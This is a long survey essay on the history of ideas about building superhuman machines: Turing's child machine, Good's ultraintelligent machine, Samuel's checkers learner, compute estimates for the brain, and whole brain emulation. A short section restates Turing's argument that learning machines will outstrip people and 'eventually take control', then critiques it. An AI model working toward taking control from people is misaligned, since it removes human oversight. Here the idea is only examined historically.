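In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing thought that something like evolution could produce a good child machine, but he expected most of an adult machine's ability to come from education. He reached this idea by estimating how long it would take to program an adult mind directly. He guessed that a machine would need to store about a billion binary digits to pass for a person in a typed conversation, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty programmers working at his pace would need fifty years, if they never had to discard any work.

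Turing therefore suggested building a child machine, a simple learning machine programmed with a child's mind and then taught what adults know. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. If he was right, programmers would only have to write the mechanism. He assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

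Before training, a present-day language model is rather like Turing's notebook, since it consists of a fairly short program and billions of random numbers. But its training is very different from a child's education. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would read about 3.5 billion words in eighty years, so reading all the training text would take thousands of lifetimes.

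### Rewards, punishments and a schoolmaster

The simplest child machines learn from rewards and punishments. A reward makes a machine more likely to repeat what it has just done, and a punishment makes it less likely. Turing tried this on paper in his 1948 report on intelligent machinery. When his machine had no rule for a situation, it chose at random. A "pleasure" signal made the choice permanent, and a "pain" signal cancelled it. In 1950 he wrote that he had taught one child machine a few things, though by a method too unorthodox to count as a real success.

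Turing also saw that rewards and punishments could be only part of an education, because each one gives the pupil at most one yes-or-no answer. Identifying a text of 1,000 letters takes about 4,700 such answers. Turing's example was a child learning the poem "Casabianca" this way, with a blow for every "no". The teacher therefore needs another way to communicate, such as a simple language for giving orders. In one version of the child machine, the teacher types "Do your homework now", and the machine records that the teacher said this. If it has also stored the rule that everything the teacher says is true, it infers that it should do its homework, and it is built to act on that conclusion.

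In his 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing worried that people might cheat by choosing lessons that built the machine up into a form they had planned. He thought this almost as bad as hiding a man inside it. He proposed giving the teaching to a schoolmaster who knew nothing about the machine's inner workings. The mechanic who built it could repair it or return it to an earlier state, but could not teach it.

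The machine in the talk keeps a list of everything it has said, heard and played, with indexes for finding similar situations. When it has to choose, it looks up what it did in those situations and whether the outcome was good or bad. At first it might go with the majority. Turing supposed that at a late stage of its education the machine would probably investigate this rule and find a better one. That would be a small piece of self-improvement, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because he thought crude rules would work reasonably well.

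### Machines that don't die

Near the end of the talk Turing predicted that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". His reasons take up only a couple of sentences, and one can set them out like this:

1. A machine can learn from experience, as a person does.
2. Machines don't die, so they keep what they have learned.
3. Machines can converse with one another and so sharpen their wits.
4. So once machines can think at all, they will soon surpass people, and eventually they will take control.

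The second and third premises are true, but people have substitutes for both advantages. They write books, which outlive them, and they talk. A long life also helps a mind only if it keeps improving. If a machine had learned all it could after forty years, living to four hundred would add very little.

Copying makes the argument much stronger. Every human physicist needs about twenty-five years of education, but a machine has to be educated only once if its owners can copy the result. Turing didn't mention copying in the talk, but his mechanic can return the machine to an earlier state, so there must be a record of that state. Anyone with the record could start a second machine from it.

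He also gave little weight to speed. In 1950 he noted that computer parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and treated this as a margin of safety to make up for inefficiencies elsewhere. A pupil who learned a thousand times faster than a child would finish a twenty-five-year education in nine days. No human teacher could keep up, so the pupil would have to learn from texts, experience or other machines.

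Good took the point about conversation further in 1962. Human committees have to communicate through speech, which is slow. Machines could exchange information so quickly that whether they were several machines or one would be a matter of definition. He imagined that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together.

### The supercritical mind

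Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people told it to do. On this view, an idea put into a machine produces a response and then dies away. Turing answered with his best-known analogy for a powerful mind, comparing the idea to a neutron entering an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. The disturbance dies out in a small pile, but in a large enough one each neutron releases more than one other on average, and the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

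He thought that most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and may turn a single idea into a whole theory. If each idea leads on average to *r* more, the total stays finite when *r* is less than 1, as with the parts list of a self-reproducing factory. If *r* is 1.1, the ideas keep multiplying, and a single idea leads to about 117 new ones in the fiftieth round alone.

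A supercritical mind has more and more ideas without redesigning itself, so *r* stays the same. In Good's loop, the designer itself improves. A reactor would match this if its neutrons built a larger pile, in which each neutron released even more neutrons. The analogy also leaves out the quality of the ideas. A person whose every idea leads to two bad ones is still supercritical, and Ashby would have pointed out that the hard part is rejecting the bad ones.

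Turing described this comparison as a recitation "tending to produce belief" and did not claim that it proved anything. It suggests that a mind might change its behaviour suddenly as it gets larger, but Turing thought the main obstacle was programming, not size.

### From a small lizard to Newton

Size matters much more in the plan that Good published in 1962:

1. Build or program a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard.
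2. At many times the expense, build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby.
3. For a small percentage more, reach the level of the baby Newton, or better.
4. Educate it.
5. Teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a machine that is larger and far more economical.

Self-improvement begins at the plan's fifth step. Until then, people do all the designing, and the machine gets better only because they enlarge and teach it. If the third step produced something better than Newton, a superhuman mind could exist before any machine had designed another.

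Good used "latent" intelligence to mean what a creature could learn, not what it already knows. He thought the lizard was the main problem because evolution had taken billions of years to produce a baby, and the human form had taken only about a million of them. If time measures difficulty, the human part is less than a thousandth of the work. But time is a doubtful measure, because modern lizards have been evolving for as long as we have without reaching human intelligence. The last step may have depended on something rarer than a long period of evolution.

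Good and Turing therefore disagreed about how much is in a child's mind before it is taught. Turing hoped it was like a nearly empty notebook, while Good called a baby a very complicated device. They agreed much more about how to teach the machine. Good wanted to begin with demonstrations, rewards and punishments, and then talk to it. In 1965 he added that the machine must learn ordinary language well, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor.

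### Counting neurons and dollars

Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He put the cost as high as $500 million, which works out to five cents a neuron, because the human cerebral cortex has some 10 billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals.

The neuron count is double what Good gave elsewhere. In 1959 he put the cortex at about 5 billion neurons and the whole brain at 10 billion, and in 1965 he again gave about 5 billion for the cortex. More recent counts are about 16 billion for the cortex and 86 billion for the whole brain. These differences matter little here because the estimate was uncertain by a factor of ten in each direction.

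The price of a neuron made a much bigger difference. In 1965 Good allowed ten dollars for each artificial neuron, two hundred times as much as before, which brought the cost of simulating a brain to about $100 billion. He doubted that anyone would pay that. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and said that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much. But he thought its builders were unlikely to get more than £100 million, a thousandth of the estimate for Keynes, and that even this might be hard to raise before the machine existed.

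Fast electronics might reduce the cost. Good expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as neurons. If each could do the work of a million neurons in turn, 10,000 components could replace 10 billion neurons. By 1965 he was less sure. Even with the same speed advantage, a machine replacing 5 billion neurons would need the equivalent of 5,000 components working at once, and the computers of the time did very little in parallel. He therefore expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be "ultraparallel", perhaps with tiny radio transmitters connecting its artificial neurons. Present-day AI chips do carry out thousands of operations at once, using wires rather than radio.

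### Would twice the money buy a better mind?

In 1965, Good replied to Bowden that a machine costing twice as much as a human-level one would probably be ultraintelligent. This claim resembles the third step of his plan. Newton's brain contained the same materials as anyone else's, in roughly the same amounts, so if a machine could match an ordinary person, matching Newton should cost little more.

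This is a reasonable argument for a machine as clever as Newton, but an ultraintelligent machine has to surpass Newton by a long way, and no human brain shows what that would require. The comparison also weakens the case for making machines larger. If Newton's brain was about the same size as other people's, then size does not explain his ability, and doubling the number of artificial neurons might increase the wrong thing.

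Good knew that whales were an awkward case. He cited a finding that they have about three times as many neurons as people, and remarked that perhaps some whales were ultraintelligent. In a note to the 1962 essay, he considered whether a very large brain might have problems of organisation it could not overcome and become "mentally unbalanced", much as businesses and countries can grow too big. This would explain why people in general aren't much cleverer than they are. But he preferred the explanation that our heads can't get much larger without making us top-heavy, a problem a machine would not have.

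Another note in the essay contains R. A. Fairthorne's written warning to Good about the opposite danger, that experiments on artificial neural networks may be very misleading if the networks have too few components. A small model of a ship or a bridge can likewise behave differently from the real thing. A small network's failure would then be weak evidence about a large one. This makes Good's plan hard to refute cheaply, because the only way to find out whether a large network will work is to build it.

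### A draughts program that beat its author

Turing's and Good's plans both need a pupil that can become better than its teacher. There was already some evidence that this was possible. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) showed that after eight to ten hours of learning, a computer could play draughts better than the person who wrote its program.

Arthur Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. Each score was a weighted sum of board features, such as how many moves each side had available. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. He did not tell it how much each feature mattered or whether it was good or bad. But he did fix the value of having more pieces than the opponent, because with its sign reversed the program would have learned to lose all its pieces.

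The program learned by comparing a quick judgement with a more careful one. Suppose it scores a position at +4, but when it looks further ahead on its next turn, the score comes out at −2. The first score was probably too high, so the program should give less weight to the features that raised it and more to those that lowered it. This works without a stronger player to correct the program's moves, because looking ahead makes even a crude scoring method more accurate.

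The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during each game, while Beta kept its weights fixed until the game ended. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring method. If Alpha lost three times, the program treated Alpha's method as faulty and changed it drastically. The program played extremely poorly in the first seven games. After 28 games it was approaching what people described as "better-than-average" play, although it still hadn't learned how to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

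Samuel later admitted that he was not a very good player, so beating him was a modest achievement. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played by mail against an improved version, and drew one hurried game over the board. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported that this kind of learning soon plateaued because the program could only weigh features that people had thought of. He had consulted some of the best players in the world, but they couldn't put most of what they knew into words. He had made no progress on getting the program to invent its own features. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the program at amateur level around the 1970s.

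So a machine can surpass its teacher and still be limited by what the teacher thought worth noticing. Samuel had considered the alternative, a general-purpose network that starts with random connections and learns everything from rewards and punishments, but he thought practical machines of this kind were a long way off. McCulloch had compared digital computers to the nervous system of a flatworm. Three years before Good proposed starting with a lizard, Samuel said that the random networks of the 1950s fell short even of the worm.

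### Learning without a list

According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), Samuel's program was fairly weak but already combined search with a scoring method learned through self-play, the two core principles of later game-playing systems. Those systems later surpassed the best human players. *A brief history of AI* (2021) traces a line from Samuel to TD-Gammon, which became one of the world's best backgammon players in 1992, and to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016.

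AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. It also had no list of features like Samuel's, because its neural network learned which features of the board mattered. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) reports that after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. Later in 2017 DeepMind used the same method to train programs to play chess, shogi and Go.

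These results establish that a machine can become better than every person at something without anyone showing it how. AlphaGo Zero did it in days rather than a lifetime, but it played nearly five million games in those three days. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000.

Successes at board games reveal less about general intelligence than early researchers would have hoped. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes a history of the field in which young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that the essence of great chess would turn out to be the core of human intellectual behaviour. But AlphaGo Zero can't hold a conversation or plan a bridge. Samuel had chosen draughts because it has definite rules, a definite goal and a signal of progress along the way, and he noted that many economically important problems lack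 such rules. The rules of a board game determine who has won, and a program can play any number of games, but Ashby's economic planner had no such rules to determine whether a plan had succeeded.

Language models avoid part of this difficulty by learning from what people have written. Turing thought a pupil would need this sort of channel besides rewards and punishments. Because the models can learn from millions of authors, they can draw on more knowledge than any one author has. Developers then use rewards to improve the models' answers, which is easiest in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work.

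### How much computing does a brain do?

If AI needs a machine about as powerful as a brain, one can try to predict when such machines will exist. A prediction Turing made in 1950 allows a rough first test. He expected that in about fifty years a machine with a storage capacity of a billion binary digits would fool an average questioner at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning. An ordinary personal computer had roughly that much memory in 2000, but no program could do this reliably.

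Hans Moravec concentrated on processing speed. In his 1976 essay *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, he argued that a shortage of it was holding AI research back. He returned to the subject in *Mind Children* in 1988 and in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), where he gave this calculation:

1. The retina at the back of the eye detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second.
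2. A computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
4. So matching the brain takes about 100,000 × 1 billion = 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The third step assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing for its size as the retina does. Nobody knew whether this was true. The retina is a convenient choice because it is one of the best understood parts of the nervous system, but it may not be typical. The calculation also assumes a program that does the retina's job without imitating each of its cells.

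Nick Bostrom, in *How long before superintelligence?* (1998), also considered a much higher estimate based on the connections between neurons. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 connections each, about 100 signals a second along each connection and 5 bits per signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), assumed 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶. With the lower estimate included, these figures differ by a factor of up to a thousand. If computers double in speed every eighteen months, an error that large in estimating the brain's power would move the predicted date by only fifteen years.

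| Forecast | Operations a second | Expected hardware | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10 million supercomputer before 2010, and a $1,000 computer by 2030 | Virginia Tech built a supercomputer this fast for about $5 million in 2003, and a $700 graphics card passed the mark in 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Cheap machines in the 2020s | A $1,600 graphics card came close in 2022 |
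| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁷ as the higher estimate | The fastest computers between 2015 and 2024 | The Summit supercomputer passed the mark in 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | A $1,000 computer by about 2020 | A $700 graphics card of 2020 reached about 3 × 10¹³ |

The comparison is rough because an instruction in Moravec's calculation is not quite the same as an operation on a graphics card. Still, Moravec and Bostrom forecast hardware well, while Kurzweil was too optimistic about cheap machines by a factor of several hundred. All three hardware forecasts were far better than Good's guess of 1978 for AI.

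By the mid-2000s the fastest supercomputers had reached 10¹⁴ operations a second, but nobody knew how to make one think. Moravec had blamed AI's earlier disappointments on slow computers. Between 1960 and 1990 researchers moved to cheaper machines as prices fell, so a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second, which he compared to the power of an insect. This helps explain why John McCarthy's Stanford project, which Moravec says set out in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, did not succeed, but it can't explain why the supercomputers of 2005 weren't intelligent.

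### The cost of an education

Part of the explanation is that these forecasts were based on how fast a brain runs and left out how long a brain takes to teach. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 10²³ in its first thirty years. A supercomputer that only matched this speed in 2005 would have needed to run until 2035 to do as much computing as an educated adult's brain has done, even if its programmers had known the best way to teach it.

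Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A training run close to that limit would use about as much computing as a thousand human brains do in their first thirty years by Moravec's estimate, or as much as one brain does by Bostrom's higher estimate.

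Better methods have mattered even more than extra computing power. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. If the computation needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues report, a training run that needs 10²⁶ operations today would have needed about 240 times as many five years ago. The number of operations needed to produce a machine that can think depends on how well people know how to teach it.

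This counts against the idea that Good's machine would only need to be larger, and partly supports Turing, who expected programming to be the main problem. But size and method are hard to separate. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find out which methods work. Some methods may also prove useful only in large models, as Fairthorne had warned.

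### What the pupils can do now

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that trained models can go beyond what their teachers knew, because no teacher can supply the answer to an open problem. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians had resolved between 1992 and 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

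Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. These figures don't suggest that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can sometimes be found through a long search without much understanding.

People designed these models and arranged their training, which began with human writing. The models have gone much further than Samuel's program, solving problems that the best mathematicians could not. In mathematics, then, Turing and Good were right that people could build a machine, teach it and be overtaken by it. A superintelligence would have to overtake people in virtually every domain, including many in which a wrong answer may go unnoticed for years.

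## Emulating brains and beings more capable than humans

Whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. Many writers call making such a copy "uploading". If a computer could run a copy of an educated adult's brain, nobody would need to design a mind, or to educate it as they would a child machine.

Three proposals start from this idea or one close to it. People could emulate an ordinary brain, then run the emulation faster than the original or in many copies. They could emulate the ablest person available, or improve an emulation once they had one. Or they could leave humans out and run the description of some other being that is already more capable. The proposals share an argument:

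1. A universal machine can carry out any computation when given its description.
2. Whatever a mind does to produce its behaviour is a computation.
3. So a universal machine with enough memory and time can behave as that mind does.
4. People can get an accurate description of a mind that is superhuman, or that would be if it ran fast enough or in enough copies.
5. People can build a computer that runs it at a useful speed.
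6. So people can build a superintelligence.

The argument that minds compute concerns only behaviour, which makes it less contentious than it may seem. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) allow that parts of brain activity might be uncomputable, as long as those parts have no relevant effect on what a person does. They think that even an emulation good enough to do a person's job needs no strong metaphysical assumptions. Whether it would be conscious is a separate question. The emulation only has to stay within the range of things the original might have done, rather than predict what the original would have done next. Small errors grow because as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, but real brains are noisy too.

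Getting the description is much harder. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network of 100 billion neurons and a million billion synapses, the connections between neurons. This is about the size that Sandberg and Bostrom assume for a human brain. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors. The program generated the connections at random whenever it needed them instead of storing them, so the network contained nobody's knowledge or memories.

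### Good's unexplained brain

In his 1958 lecture, published the following year, Good disputed the view that nobody can imitate intelligence without understanding exactly what it is. He argued that people might be able to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it.

Good thought that much of the cortex's fine wiring at birth must be random, because even identical twins have different fingerprints and the cortex is far more complicated than a fingerprint. A machine could then also start with random fine wiring and learn the rest, without copying a particular person's brain. He also mentioned John Griffith's suggestion that researchers simulate animals with very few neurons. Half a century later, Sandberg and Bostrom listed the small network that controls a lobster's stomach among the few that researchers had modelled in close to full detail.

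In 1965, Good allowed $100 billion for simulating a brain, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. That would pay for 10 billion neurons, which was his 1959 figure for the whole brain. But he wrote that the money might simulate "a whole man", and in 1959 he had put the entire nervous system at about 100 billion neurons, which would cost a trillion dollars. The sum also includes nothing for finding out how the neurons connect. This omission matters little if the wiring can be random and the machine is taught afterwards, but copying an educated adult would require tracing thousands of connections for every neuron.

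### Moravec's operation

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea of replacing a brain piece by piece to J. D. Bernal, who suggested in 1929 that people might exchange their brain cells for synthetic ones without interrupting consciousness. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a city's central computer stores the minds of its inhabitants between lives.

*After Life* (Moravec, 1989) retells an operation that Hans Moravec described in *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake and places its hand, which is full of microscopic instruments, on the brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres and record the signals passing between the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a thorough knowledge of how human brains are built to write a program that imitates this layer. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and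 the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match the tissue's almost perfectly.

The patient then gets a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes override the tissue and feed the program's signals to the rest of the brain. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and moves on to the layer below. Once the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws the hand, the old body dies, and the patient wakes in a new body.

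This procedure replaces one large test with many small ones, since the program for each layer only has to match the tissue it replaces. But a comparison lasting minutes can test only what the tissue does in those minutes. The program could fail to reproduce part of a childhood memory that doesn't come up during surgery, or the slow changes in a layer as the patient learns, without the patient noticing.

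Sandberg and Bostrom think gradual replacement is unlikely to come first. The equipment would have to scan a living, changing brain while working as part of it, and anyone who had such equipment could more easily take apart a dead brain. Moravec's surgeon also relies on magnetic resonance imaging, in which the drift of water molecules blurs anything smaller than about 7.7 thousandths of a millimetre. Tracing the thinnest nerve fibres requires a resolution about 1,500 times finer. The roadmap therefore concentrates on slicing up a preserved brain and photographing it with electron microscopes.

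In Moravec's account, machines are already far cleverer than people when one of them performs the operation, and the patients want to avoid spending a long life "staring stupidly" at the machines. He was therefore not offering the operation as the way to build the first superintelligence. In his essay *The Age of Robots*, he calls the direct imitation of nervous systems very slow, partly because examining a working brain is tedious. He expected robotics to make faster progress.

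He did see one great advantage in copying. Engineers who want a program to do the job of a few hundred neurons may be able to use an efficient method, but they have to find it. *Ripples and Puddles*, another of his essays, points out that modelling each neuron separately makes the search simpler, though it rules out such shortcuts and so takes more computing, perhaps a lot more. With good models of neurons and a wiring diagram, AI would become a problem of instruments and computing power.

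### How fine the copy must be

A program that lets a modern computer run old video games imitates the old machine's processor and memory but ignores the currents in its circuits. The details of the currents don't affect the game as long as each circuit is clearly on or off. Sandberg and Bostrom call this "scale separation", and their project depends on the brain having it somewhere between the scale of atoms and that of the whole organ. The brain might not have it, since some systems don't. In a turbulent fluid, for example, small swirls keep affecting large ones, so nobody can predict the flow exactly without following the small swirls too.

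They describe eleven levels of detail and estimate what most would require. This table lists six, with the year in which a $1 million machine might be fast enough for each.

| What the software represents | Storage in terabytes | Operations a second | Year, by supercomputer or ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 or 2023 |
| Each neuron's firing and each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
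| Electrical state of many small compartments in each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| Also the small molecules in each compartment | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |
| Also proteins and gene activity | 10 million | 10²⁶ | 2048 or 2093 |
| Every molecule separately | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 or 2201 |

The roadmap came out of a 2007 workshop, where participants in an informal poll favoured something between the second and fourth rows, a range that spans a factor of ten million in computing power. Bostrom's higher estimate from 1998, about 10¹⁷ operations a second, falls just below that range. The roadmap classes his estimate with the electrical models in the third row, but its own figure for such models is 100,000 times higher. In 1998 Bostrom was counting the signals a brain handles, and he expected researchers to discover how brains learn and then teach a machine like a child. The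 roadmap's figure instead includes all the work of recalculating the state of every compartment 10,000 times a second, whether or not the brain's thinking depends on it.

A budget of $1 billion brings the dates forward by about 11 years on the supercomputer trend and 19 on the other. A machine for the second row should then have arrived in 2008 on the supercomputer trend, or in 2023 on the other. Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, was the first to pass 10¹⁸ operations a second on the standard test, in 2022. The slower trend has therefore been much more accurate, and on that trend a billion-dollar machine for the third row would arrive in about 2049.

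How good the emulation must be also depends on its purpose. The roadmap distinguishes a "species generic" emulation, which behaves and learns as humans in general do, from an "individual" one, which keeps most of one person's memories and skills. A generic emulation could be enough to make a fast artificial mind, if someone then educated it. Copying a great physicist requires an individual emulation, because the physicist's expertise lies in those memories and skills.

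### What brain maps contain

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate. Computers were already fast enough for the brain of a snail or a fruit fly, but nobody knew how those brains were wired. Biologists had one nearly complete wiring map, published in 1986, of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*.

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Researchers had cut the brain into thousands of slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software then traced each neuron from slice to slice, and people corrected its mistakes. A year later a team led by researchers at the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which together contain about 166,000 neurons.

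Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map of the female fly's brain into a simulation in 2024. Every simulated neuron follows the same rule. It keeps a running total of incoming signals, which fades over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets how strongly one affects the other. When the researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which intermediate neurons this response required, and experiments on live flies confirmed many of the predictions. The model did well on the circuit for cleaning the antennae too.

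This is impressive for such a crude rule, and suggests that wiring alone explains a lot. But these are only short reactions to a stimulus. The simulated brain is silent until someone stimulates it, has no hunger, and learns nothing, so a fly with only these abilities would not live long.

The mouse work is at an earlier stage. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about a five-hundredth of the brain, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, and trained an artificial neural network to predict how such neurons respond to new videos. Because that network learned from the recordings and does not copy the wiring, it imitates the neurons' responses well without emulating the mechanism that produces them.

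Later in 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated an entire mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. They based the connections on data pooled from many animals. The simulation is far more realistic than Izhikevich's random network, but it does not replicate any individual mouse's cortex or contain a mouse's memories.

Electron microscope images show where synapses are and roughly how large, but they do not directly show how strong each one is, how it changes with experience, or how an individual neuron responds to its inputs. They also miss most of the chemical signals that travel between neurons without a synapse. In 2023, researchers at Princeton stimulated a roundworm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, and the responses often differed from what the worm's wiring diagram predicted.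 Nearly forty years after that diagram was published, nobody could reproduce the full behaviour of this animal with 302 neurons, and a lack of computing power was certainly not the reason.

Researchers may be able to infer some of the missing values. Another group built a model of part of the fly's visual system, took its wiring from the map, and set the unknown properties of the neurons by training the network to detect motion. Many of the model's neurons then behaved much like the real ones. This method works when researchers know what a circuit is for, so it would be harder to apply to the part of a physicist's brain that holds an unfinished theory.

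The amount of data is another obstacle. A map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, published in 2024, took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a whole brain of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres would need 1.7 billion terabytes, close to the billion that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for a complete set of images. They thought the most likely bottlenecks were computing power and money for scanning. The roundworm case suggests that measurement is another. As of mid-2026, emulating a human being was still almost entirely theoretical.

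### If uploads come first

The economist Robin Hanson (1994) asked in *If Uploads Come First* what would happen if emulation arrived before human-level AI. He compared emulation to "porting" software, or moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer can port a program without understanding what it does, as long as they understand the language it is written in. For a brain, the language would be the behaviour of synapses and cells. Hanson thought AI might be one of the hardest design problems people ever face, in which case computers could match the brain's power long before anyone knew how to program them to be intelligent.

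So far, AI has advanced faster than brain emulation. AI systems now prove theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove, while researchers have not yet emulated even a worm. But Hanson's account of what emulations could do, if they existed, doesn't depend on which technology comes first.

The greatest advantage of emulations is that anyone who has one can copy it, and a copy of a trained adult can start work at once. Hanson imagined a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If even a few lawyers reason this way, they will keep making copies until wages fall to the lowest that any of them will accept, and a large share of contract lawyers could end up as copies of one person. The number of emulations could grow as fast as factories could build computers to run them.

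### A thousand years of thought in a year

Copies can also run fast. After Moravec's patient has settled into the new body, switching the computer from "slow" to "fast" makes the patient think a thousand times as quickly as before. At that speed, a forty-year career takes about two weeks.

An emulation that runs a thousand times as fast needs a thousand times as many operations a second. If modelling each neuron's firing is enough, emulating one person at that speed would take 10²¹ operations a second instead of 10¹⁸, or about a thousand machines like Frontier.

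The speedup also applies only to thinking. Suppose a chemist's project takes a year, nine-tenths of it thought and one-tenth waiting for reactions to finish. At a thousand times human speed, the thinking takes about eight hours, but the waiting still takes five weeks, which the chemist would experience as a century. The project therefore goes only about ten times as fast. In general, if a fraction *w* of the work can't be accelerated, the whole project can't go more than 1/*w* times as fast, however fast the thinking becomes.

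*Pigs in Cyberspace*, also by Moravec, observes that when everything in a computer-generated world speeds up, its inhabitants at first seem to notice no difference. Problems come from things that stay slow. Hanson expected fast uploads to find ordinary computers sluggish and the Earth very large, because messages would take so long to cross it. He suggested that uploads who wanted bodies as fast as their minds could use smaller bodies. By his calculation, a body 7 millimetres tall could move about 260 times as fast as ours and would use 16 watts, so it would glow like Tinkerbell in air.

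A mind with only human abilities might not make good use of a thousand years. Hanson warned that after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, uploads might go mad or gradually lose the ability to learn. Their owners could restart them from an earlier backup, but a restarted mind would have to read its predecessor's notes, as human scientists do.

An emulation that did forty years' work in a fortnight would greatly exceed human performance by any ordinary standard in mathematics, programming and other work that is nearly all thought. In those fields it would be a superintelligence, though one of speed. In biology or engineering the advantage could shrink to a factor of ten or less. Some problems may also be beyond human minds however long they work. Vinge made this point in 1993 by asking whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.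 The analogy is not conclusive, because people, unlike dogs, can write things down, build on them and invent new methods. Brains much like medieval ones produced most of the advances that separate modern science from medieval science, although this took very many brains and a great many experiments.

Genewein and colleagues set the standard at beating tens of thousands of experts who work for ten years, and doing it perhaps ten times sooner. Ten thousand experts put in 100,000 years of work in a decade. One emulation running at a thousand times human speed puts in 1,000 years of work in a single year, so about a hundred of them would match the experts' total in that time. Emulating them at the level of individual neurons would take 10²³ operations a second, or the computing power of 100,000 Frontier supercomputers. They would also have to be as useful together as a real crowd of experts,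 and Hanson noted that a family of copies would lack diversity of thought, a handicap in creative work. A hundred copies of one chemist would lack a geologist's expertise, though at this speed some of them could learn geology in a few days, to the extent that it can be learned by reading.

Emulating an ordinary brain could in principle lead to a group that is superintelligent because its members work together at high speed, even if none of them has a thought beyond the ability of an ordinary brain.

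### Copying the ablest, and altering the copy

Emulating an exceptional person would help, because copying would make such people much less scarce. If one mathematician in a million can solve a certain kind of problem, every emulation in a team could be a copy of that mathematician. This would raise the team's average ability to that of its best member, but copying alone would not make any emulation more capable than the person copied.

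Hanson's market wouldn't necessarily favor the best minds. Investors would lend money to capable people who would work for low wages, value life even when it was hard, and accept the deletion of copies that went broke. He thought billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all the jobs. A genius who hated the idea of being copied would have no successors. As with von Neumann's machines, intelligence would spread only as far as it helped with reproduction, though in this case employers would pay for intelligence.

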